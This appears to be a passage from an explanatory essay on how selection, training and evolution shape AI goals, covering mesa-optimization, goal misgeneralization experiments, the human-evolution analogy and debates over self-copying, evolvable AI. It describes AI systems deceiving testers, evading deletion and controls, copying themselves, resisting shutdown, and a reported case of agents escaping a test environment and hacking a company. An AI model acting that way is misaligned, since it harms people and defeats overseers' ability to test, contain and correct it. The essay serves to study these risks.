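| Never opens | no | no | no | no |
| Always opens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Opens only for people without tickets | no | no | yes | yes |

Any other choice of 12 inputs would also leave 16 functions. The designer of this gate could test the last four inputs, but the number of inputs doubles with each extra digit. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 inputs, and a million tests would leave 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions, a number with more than 14,000 decimal digits.

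The intended function's chance can be higher than 1 in 16, because variation tends to produce simple forms more often, as it did with Johnston and colleagues' tile shapes. The intended function depends only on the ticket, whereas each of the other 15 also checks for darkness and rain. If each of those 15 arises a thousandth as often as the intended one, a program that passes the tests has a 98.5% chance of being the right one.

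Simplicity helps the designer only when the intended function is the simplest one that passes the tests. If every ticket holder in the tests had come at rush hour and everyone else at quiet times, a program that opened the gate at rush hour would also have passed, and been just as simple.

A population can also lose the intended function after finding it. All 16 functions have the same score, so selection doesn't stop genetic drift from replacing one with another. Suppose one offspring in 1,000 has a mutation that changes an answer for dark, rainy conditions. A population of N then gets N/1,000 such mutants per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over, so on average one takes over every 1,000 generations.

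### Being selected for a goal and pursuing one

The gate program has no goals, but a more capable program might choose its actions by comparing their likely results. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything itself.

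If training produces an optimizer, there are two objectives to keep apart. The base objective is the one that training uses to score the system. The mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below", is the one the system uses to choose its actions. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship in two lines, which in words are:

- training picks the program θ whose behaviour π scores highest on the base objective
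- program θ picks the behaviour π that scores highest on its mesa-objective

The mesa-objective does not appear in the first line. Training can favour a program only for its behaviour, whatever objective produced that behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a lamp that turns on ten seconds after a button is pressed and can't be turned on any other way. Training rewards a system whenever the lamp is lit. A system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to have the lamp lit will both press as often as they can and get the same score. If someone later disconnects the button, only the first has a reason to keep pressing it.

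They also describe cleaning robots that would do well in training for the wrong reasons:

- A robot that values sweeping dusty floors might scatter the dust again so that it can sweep it up.
- A robot that values having dust in its vacuum cleaner might start on the soil in a plant pot.
- A robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist might clean well because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would stop when it learned the truth.

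The third robot is the most awkward for a developer, because it becomes less useful as its understanding improves.

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect unintended objectives. Unintended objectives far outnumber intended ones, so some will probably be simpler. They can also require less computation. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain. These reasons are arguments rather than measured results, and Hubinger and colleagues say that no complete theory predicts when they apply.

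A system might understand the base objective and satisfy it only as a means to something else. It would then behave well as long as that served its purpose, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish it from a system that pursued the objective for its own sake. Ofria's self-copying programs, which stopped copying when they detected the test environment, behaved similarly without having goals or understanding anything.

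A speaker in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about these arguments, objects that experience shows training can shape what goes on inside a system, since developers train networks for very specific tasks and get networks that do them. That is strong evidence about situations similar to those in training, but weaker evidence about situations where two goals that used to lead to the same behaviour would lead to different behaviour.

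### Agents that learned a neighbouring goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues deliberately created such situations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained neural networks to play simple video games, then changed the games. In CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin.

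These agents had not found an exploit, because the scoring rule gave points only for reaching the coin, exactly as intended. Three other experiments had similar results:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent could reach | Ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
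| Maze with a coloured object | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In the last game, the agents got points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. In the test, the extra keys were worthless.

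The maze with the coloured object had no right answer, because training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. The agents generalized by colour, which would have been the wrong result for a designer who wanted them to seek lines.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They define it as occurring when an agent scores badly in the new environment, but the pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour there better than a policy with no goal does. The definition concerns behaviour, so an agent can meet it without having anything like a thought about the end of the level. The CoinRun agents may not even have had a single goal. The part of the network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to assign a high value to a location.

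*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples from several kinds of deep learning system and stresses that the problem can occur even when the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both faults, since developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalize badly from it.

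### Training on the cases that separate two goals

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more often in the test. In the maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right, and the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide to where the cheese was.

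*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines why a few such cases may not be enough if agents are trained for a high average score. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end and misses that coin averages 9.99 points per level, and an agent that looks for coins averages 10. Training that gets close to the best average without reaching it could produce either agent.

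The paper proposes using regret instead, the gap between an agent's score in a level and the best score possible there. In the unusual level, the first agent has a regret of 10 and the second has none. Training that minimizes the largest expected regret therefore clearly distinguishes the two agents, however rare the level is. The paper shows that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In experiments on simple grid worlds, regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than randomly varying the levels did, though they did not always find the policies the theory requires.

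The same difficulty would arise in an evolutionary search that adds up scores. Suppose 100 agents play the same 1,000 levels, and 99 of them run to the end while one looks for coins. Under fitness-proportional selection, the coin-seeker has an advantage of about 0.1%. Kimura's formula gives it a 1.1% chance of taking over, hardly better than the 1% chance of a neutral variant. Lexicase selection compares candidates one level at a time. If the agents tie on all the other levels, only the unusual level separates them, and the coin-seeker becomes the parent of the entire next generation.

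All of these methods need at least one test in which the two goals lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues could easily supply one because they knew which two goals they were comparing. A developer who hasn't thought of the unintended goal won't know which test to add, though an automatic search for levels with high regret might find a suitable one.

### What these experiments can show about evolved systems

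The agents in these experiments learned by gradient descent, so the results can't show how often evolution would produce the same mistakes.

Evolution has the same basic problem, because it also scores behaviour on a limited set of situations. But the search method affects which of the passing functions is found. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope writes that he has no strong expectation about whether gradient descent or evolution would find simpler functions if each trained a network on the same task. The figures of 2% and 89% could be quite different for evolved agents, and could also vary with the encoding.

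Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies move a language model's weights much further than the gradient-based method GRPO does, and mostly at random. If some of that movement affects what a model does in untested situations, two evolved models with equal scores could differ more in those situations than two models trained by gradients, though no experiment described here tests this.

### The argument from human evolution

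Human beings are the best-known case of an evolutionary process producing minds with goals. Several writers on AI safety have used this case to argue that selection doesn't give a system the goal it was selected for. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured people who left more copies of their genes, both through their own children and by helping relatives. Biologists call this inclusive fitness.
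2. It produced people who want food, sex, friendship and many other things, but who rarely care about the frequency of their genes.
3. Among our ancestors, satisfying these wants usually led to surviving children. Modern people can satisfy many of them while using contraception.
4. An AI system selected by some criterion may likewise come to want something else, and act on it when circumstances change.

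Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and say they don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. They also point out a difference from machine learning. Evolution had to specify the brain through DNA, and early humans could not learn from their surroundings that genes existed, so a desire to spread genes would have required an inborn model of genetics. A desire for food could refer to things people could see and taste.

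Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of the view that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, rely on the analogy more heavily. Yudkowsky's example is ice cream. People evolved to like honey and cooked gazelle, but ice cream's mix of sugar, salt and fat suits their taste buds better than anything their ancestors ate. Soares adds a claim about timing, known as the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to start working in many new areas at once, and its apparently good goals to fail at the same time.

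### Whether fitness was ever the target

Some critics reject the first step because observers work out fitness in nature after selection has happened. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the places where they rested, and pale ones spread again when the air became cleaner. A biologist can say that selection favoured fitter moths both times, even though it favoured opposite colours. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a goal that evolution pursues.

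If that is right, the human case looks more reassuring. Selection favoured particular desires, including wanting to have children and to look after them, and most people still have these desires. People who choose not to have children are usually acting on other desires that selection also favoured. An AI developer can keep rewarding the same thing throughout training, so training should be more likely than evolution to produce a system that pursues what was selected for.

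Defenders of the analogy reply that each colour spread because it helped moths survive and reproduce, so the two episodes have something in common. They also argue that it doesn't matter whether evolution had a single target. Sexual desire once led fairly reliably to children, and now it often doesn't, although the desire has hardly changed. A system can keep the drives it was selected for and still stop producing the result that made selection favour them.

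This reply is convincing, but it narrows the conclusion. It gives no reason to expect new goals to appear when a system becomes more capable. Surprises are more likely to come from general drives such as curiosity or fear of death, which can lead to new behaviour that still serves familiar values. Those drives helped people eradicate smallpox in a way our ancestors could not have imagined, though they would probably have been glad of the result.

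### Whether human numbers count as success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell grants that evolution didn't build people to aim only at spreading their genes, though he thinks some people do consciously aim at something like it. He says the outcome is what matters, and by his reckoning humans have done over 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He also argues that if intelligence often caused species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations built by extinct intelligent animals, and we don't.

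Commenters on the essay objected that selection raises a gene's share of the population, not the number of individuals. Suppose carriers of gene A always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene harms everyone as it spreads. Non-carriers average 1.05 offspring each when the gene is absent, and their average falls steadily to 0.85 as the gene's share rises to 100%. The gene goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 96 generations. Once everyone has it, the average is 1.1 × 0.85, or 0.935, so a population that used to grow by 5% per generation shrinks by 6.5%. The aggressive hens in Muir's cages posed a similar problem, since they could gain by harming their neighbours.

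Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, which tends to limit genes like this. The commenters think selection among genes within a species is much stronger. Either way, a large population doesn't show what its members want, but it is evidence that evolved minds can drift away from the criterion without dying out, which counts against the most pessimistic use of the analogy.

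Success across a population is less useful to someone who wants to rely on one AI system. A species can flourish even if many of its members have no children, because others make up for them. If people gave a single system control over something important, nothing would make up for its failure.

### Whether evolution resembles training

Pope's objection concerns what selection acts on. He compares human and AI learning at three levels:

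| Level | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of brain cells | Activity of the network |

Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and its sense of what is rewarding, and each person then formed values from experience. Gradient descent acts at the later stage, where values form, so developers shape an AI's behaviour and values much more directly. Pope notes that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have favoured brains that learned to value it. An AI system trained on human writing will probably have a concept of human values.

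Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, concludes that the usual comparison is wrong. Modern people are new learners trained in the modern environment from birth, rather than a trained system moved into it. They like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding. The lesson he draws for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he admits this can be hard when developers use learned reward functions they don't fully understand.

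In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that explaining why something happened does not make it irrelevant. He argues that if people cared mainly about their genetic fitness, everyone would have counted that as a reason for optimism about AI, so the fact that they don't must count at least slightly against optimism. He also finds little comfort in the idea that values depend on the details of training, since developers keep changing those details as they build more capable systems.

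Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence, but Pope's distinction makes it weak evidence about how far a directly trained system will stray. The CoinRun agents are better evidence. Their designers rewarded behaviour directly and never rewarded a bad action, yet the agents still ran past the coin, so Pope's advice would not have helped.

The second step of the original argument still holds despite these objections, since most people don't pursue genetic fitness as such. The third holds in a weaker form: the same desires can lead to different results in a new environment. The fourth holds as a warning that a system may have learned something other than the criterion. The human case doesn't show that an AI's goals will usually be far from what its developers wanted, or that the difference will appear suddenly.

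Pope's distinction also applies within evolutionary computation. NEAT and evolution strategies select networks whose weights already determine their behaviour, so people who use them are in much the same position as developers who use gradient descent. AutoML-Zero evolved learning rules, and Clune's AI-generating algorithms would evolve both the learners and the environments they learn in. In those systems, as in nature, selection acts on how a system learns, and the system then acquires its behaviour from experiences that people may not have checked, so the human precedent applies most closely to them. The precedent would also become more relevant to ordinary AI systems if they kept learning after release, because later experience could reinforce behaviour that their developers would not have rewarded.

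## Who selects once AI systems are copied and compete

In most of the searches described so far, people wrote the scoring rule and controlled which candidates were copied. Lewontin's conditions imply that evolution doesn't require people to do either.

### Tierra

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. He wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions and did nothing except copy itself. Tierra had no task and no score, so a variant became common only by copying itself quickly and staying in memory for a long time.

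Parasites soon evolved. One had only 45 instructions because it had lost the ones that do the copying, and it ran a neighbour's instead. With less to copy, it could make up to 1.8 times as many offspring in the same processor time, but it could not reproduce if its hosts became too scarce. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, hosts then evolved resistance, other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded groups of cooperating programs.

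Ray still controlled much of the process. He designed the instructions, set the mutation rate and the size of the memory, and wrote a routine that deleted programs when the memory filled up, mostly the oldest and those that made errors. He also decided how to divide processor time among the programs. Short programs have an advantage if every program gets the same amount, but length matters much less if a program's share is proportional to its length. Ray could therefore influence which programs evolved without inspecting any of them. The programs also ran on a simulated processor, so they couldn't spread to other computers, and Ray could end the run at any time.

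### Hendrycks's argument

Companies that build AI want useful products, so it may seem unlikely that anything like Tierra's parasites would evolve among them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition could produce selfish AI anyway, meaning systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. He has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Developers build many different systems and copy the features of successful ones, and some systems spread more than others.
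2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks expects companies to check their AI agents carefully at first, then drop the checks to save time and money. Companies that kept the checks would lose business to those that didn't. He compares an agent given the rule "don't break the law" with one given the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can and has extra options. If those options are profitable, other companies will copy the second agent. A few developers building altruistic systems would not prevent this, because less altruistic systems would outcompete theirs.

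Whether the second agent does better depends on law enforcement. Suppose breaking the law adds 2 units to a company's profit and getting caught costs 50. With a 5% chance of getting caught, breaking the law loses an average of 0.5 units, so the honest agent does better. With a 1% chance, it gains an average of 1.5 units. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore holds only if people are bad at detecting or punishing the harm. He expects them to get worse at it, because selfish agents would deceive their overseers and persuade them to give up more control.

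### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

In 2025 the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense covers anything that meets Lewontin's three conditions, including dog breeding, which has often produced meek and obedient animals because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Hendrycks's second premise is plausible only in the narrow sense of blind selection, in which nobody with foresight decides what reproduces.

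Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AI systems meet the standard because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select them for how efficiently they kill.

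To explain why the two kinds of selection differ, Boudry and Friederich use an idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely each one resembles a textbook case of evolution. They include how accurately parents pass on their traits, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with textbook cases on these dimensions and others:

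| Dimension | Textbook case of evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with some errors | Can be almost exact, and it is unclear where most changes will come from |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Direction of changes | Random | Engineers can predict some of the effects |
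| Selection | Blind | By people with goals |

The factors in the first three rows affect how well evolution can build complicated adaptations, but they have little bearing on whether those adaptations will be selfish. A large redesign could produce a selfish system as easily as a docile one. The reassurance comes mainly from the last row, as Boudry and Friederich recognize when they say that guidance matters more in selection than in variation.

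### A market that selected for wrong answers

Boudry and Friederich accept that a market can produce results that nobody in it intended, but deny that market competition amounts to blind selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how such unintended results can arise.

Each simulated market had 20 agents. All of them used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers then used one of two rules:

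- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token an agent wrote cost one unit, so it broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. Its prompt was a version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, reworded by the language model. In a third condition without money, they removed two agents at random each round and picked the parents at random. No agent learned the rules or received any feedback. These are averages over ten runs of each condition:

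| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market had no rule about accuracy. Agents that wrote less also did less of the working the problems require, so the fall in accuracy was a correlated response. Rewording the prompts doesn't explain the fall, because accuracy tended to rise under random replacement, though that rise could be due to chance. Selection was also very strong, and in eight of the ten token-market runs every agent in the final population descended from the same founder.

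The experiment supports part of Hendrycks's first premise, since competition changed a trait that nobody had put a price on. It doesn't support his second, because the agents became inaccurate, not selfish. The researchers also chose two traits they knew were connected, and agents in their market kept getting paid for wrong answers. Real customers would often notice such errors and go elsewhere, so the result is more relevant to work that customers can't easily check.

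### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. They introduced the distinction between breeder scenarios, which people control, and ecosystem scenarios, which people don't. They argue that selfish copying in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs such as those in Tierra.

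The three researchers think such systems could be dangerous long before they matched human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The researchers acknowledge that current AI systems depend on people to maintain them, and that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe.

Boudry responded with a letter to PNAS. He agrees that an ecosystem of self-copying AI would be dangerous but thinks it is much further away. In a longer version of the letter, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he objects to using the Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence that AI is getting closer to such an ecosystem. People chose the machine's benchmarks, and none of its agents reproduced outside the experiment.

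In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, though they say evolution did not produce this ability. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society.

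In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this kind of precaution ignores what people lose when a technology is restricted. He gives the example of European countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease itself caused far more clots. But he and Müller and colleagues all support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so in practice they disagree only about further restrictions. Müller and colleagues want centralized human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Such control would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify.

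### Many users with different aims

Müller and colleagues argue that control is already spread too widely for the comparison with breeding to hold. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that this is still breeding. Thousands of people created dog breeds and medieval crops without any central plan, and their different tastes led to many breeds. On his view, a variety of users should therefore make it less likely that all AI becomes selfish in the same way.

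His argument works if each group of users develops its own line of models. Suppose ten equally large groups each favour a different trait with a strength of 1, and all ten also favour flattery with a strength of 0.2. With ten separate lines, each line would change mainly in the trait its group wants. If everyone shares a single model, the average pressure towards each group's trait falls to 0.1, but the pressure towards flattery is still 0.2. Averaging weakens the preferences that differ between groups, so the preference they share becomes the strongest influence.

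Users showed some of this influence in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, whose April update OpenAI had withdrawn for flattering people too much. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days, and it also made GPT-5 warmer.

The episode resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. The users who protested wanted to keep a product they enjoyed, and probably few thought about what later models should be like. Their preferences still affected which model stayed in use and how its successor behaved. This result fits the prediction in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that selecting AI to please people will produce submissive, flattering systems, not dominant ones.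 The paper warns that such systems could confirm users' unrealistic beliefs.

GPT-4o stayed under human control because it could not copy itself and OpenAI could still switch it off. The company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, it could not have withdrawn every copy, but people would still have decided which copies to run.

Many users can therefore count as breeders, as Boudry says, but human selection can still produce harmful AI. He compares AI that people select for engagement to cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and says the harm in both cases comes from human intentions. Knowing this may help governments decide whom to regulate, but it doesn't make the product less harmful.

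### Selection for intelligence

Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits such as milk yield and body size, which don't help an animal escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues warn that this closes the cognitive gap that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

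Chess is a poor test of this because a program can play perfectly without knowing anything about its operators or the computer it runs on. A general-purpose agent that writes software and deals with people needs skills that could also help it get around restrictions. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems would be more useful.

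Breeders would ask how strongly ability and controllability are correlated. By the rule derived from Lande's equation, if the correlation were −0.3, developers who kept controllability constant would lose 9% of their progress in ability. If it were strongly negative, they would lose most of that progress, and many would be tempted to accept less control. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI, and it could even be positive. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who reports that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as people want. But developers train models with such tests in mind, so the scores may not reflect how the models behave in other situations.

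Commenters on Boudry's second essay pointed to an incident in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One commenter described this as functional self-preservation. The incident shows that capable agents can defeat controls, which weakens the comparison with chess programs. It isn't evidence that AI has begun to evolve a drive to survive, because these agents did not descend from generations of agents that had spread by escaping.

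### Rare failures and deception

Even if developers keep control of reproduction, they still need to know which systems are safe to copy. Müller and colleagues say tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning they examine behaviour instead of internal workings.

Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A test with 10,000 randomly chosen uses has only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If the system then handles 100 million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests in a row without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Testing could easily miss a fault that appears only after a particular sequence of ten letters, because there are about 141 trillion sequences to try.

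Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But testing only behaviour is riskier for AI, because every copy of a faulty model has the same fault, while one dangerous dog can hurt only the people around it. Still, "inevitably" may be too strong. Yang and colleagues found internal signals linked to flattery, and similar methods may reveal some dangerous faults that tests of behaviour miss.

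Tests are even less reliable if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is circular, because a system would need to be selfish already to have a reason to deceive its breeders. Ofria's self-copying programs are a counterexample, because they evolved to behave differently in his test without any intentions.

Boudry accepts that blind selection can produce this kind of deception, but he thinks that current language models only imitate deception found in human writing. He adds that developers select against deception by retraining models when they discover it. This can work even when tests are imperfect. If 1% of variants are deceptive and each test catches nine in ten of them at random, about 0.1% of the remaining variants will be deceptive. Deceptive variants would then have to leave ten times as many offspring as honest ones to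 keep their share of the population. But if some form of deception always goes undetected, the test gives honest variants no advantage over variants that use it.

### Containment and evasion

Müller and colleagues compare trying to contain self-copying AI to using antibiotics. They argue that any imperfect control will favour whatever can get around it.

Suppose that a million copies of a program are spreading without permission. Their number doubles each week, and defenders then delete 60% of them, so the population shrinks by 20% a week. Another 100 copies have an inherited change that helps them hide, so defenders delete only 45% of those, and this group grows by 10% a week. After 32 weeks the total has fallen to about 2,900, but nearly three-quarters of the remaining copies are the kind that hide better. The total then starts to rise, and it is back above a million by week 97.

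This supports Müller and colleagues' warning, but it doesn't show that control has to be perfect. If defenders could delete 55% of the evasive copies each week, that group would shrink by 10% a week. In this example, any deletion rate above 50% is enough if defenders can achieve it against every variant. Evasive copies would still make up a growing share of the shrinking population, so defenders would need to eliminate the whole population before an even more evasive variant appeared. People eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, but it is the only infectious human disease they have eradicated.

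Boudry also expects that AI spreading on its own would be very hard to eliminate. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a permanent winner. People could use docile AI systems to hunt feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and thinks feral AI could threaten human survival only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond.

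Computer viruses may be a misleading guide, however. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most viruses as only a marginal case of evolution, because the viruses copy themselves without mutating. Decades of fighting them therefore give little evidence about programs that do evolve. A parasite can also cause enormous harm without killing off its hosts, so the lack of a permanent winner is only limited reassurance.

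### AI systems that choose their successors

AI systems might also select their own successors deliberately, a possibility that the breeder and ecosystem scenarios leave out. Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI system with foresight could plan its own evolution according to explicit criteria, so escaping human control would not necessarily lead to blind selection.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats the copying and competition of AI systems as a separate kind of evolution. In its Darwinian form, selection acts on existing variants; in its Lamarckian form, later systems inherit what earlier ones learned; and in its agent-directed form, the AI system also decides where to search for improvements. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep some control at first, because they will decide which systems get computing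 resources and therefore which lines of descent grow.

Foresight makes such evolution less like Tierra, but it helps people only if the systems doing the selecting have the same goals as people. The argument that human selection favours docility wouldn't apply, because people would no longer be selecting.

Blind selection would not always favour harmful behaviour either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a model in which helping people slows an AI system's immediate reproduction but makes people better able to support AI systems. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour because this gives the best long-run growth. If the help reaches its target with less than a certain accuracy, however, selection favours no helpful behaviour. This result offers less hope if AI systems can obtain computers and electricity without people's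 support.

### Signs of a move from breeding to an ecosystem

Other researchers responded to the PNAS paper by asking how anyone would recognize the change. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that the distinction between the two scenarios will be difficult to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. They list five properties to assess. Applied to the two scenarios, these would give the following signs:

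| Property | Breeder scenario | Ecosystem scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Making copies | People approve new copies | Agents start copies on computers they obtained themselves |
| Inheritance | Developers know which prompts, memories and tools pass to new versions | Copies pass on changes that nobody recorded |
| Variation | People review changes before use | Agents rewrite themselves and immediately run the result |
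| Selection | Versions spread because people choose them | Versions spread because they make money, hold attention or avoid deletion |
| Access to the outside world | Agents work in restricted environments | Agents can freely use websites, cloud computers or robots |

Any one of these signs could appear without the others. A company might let agents start thousands of copies for a task and still be able to stop them all. The clearest test is whether copies keep running and multiplying after their developers and users have tried to shut them down. If they do, people no longer control reproduction.

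Investigators could also check whether selection is changing the population in ways that nobody chose. They would record how many copies each version leaves and measure traits such as how often it resists a shutdown command. If versions that resist more also leave more copies, the selection term of the Price equation is positive for resistance. To attribute a rise in resistance to selection, they would need a comparison like Pilgrim and colleagues' random replacement, because changes in prompts or code may make some traits more common without any selection.

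Failed attempts to remove copies would also provide evidence. If the surviving copies are harder to find than earlier ones, and their descendants are equally hard to find, the removal attempts are selecting for copies that evade detection.

Rana and Singh would require developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Before a release, developers would have to show that a system can't obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and that it passes shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these requirements are pass-or-fail. Rana and Singh don't say how much unsupervised copying or variation would make a system evolvable enough to need stricter controls.

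Ancestry records would cover only systems whose developers keep such records. A copy running on a stolen account would not appear in them, and investigators might first notice it through an unexplained computing bill or unusual network traffic.
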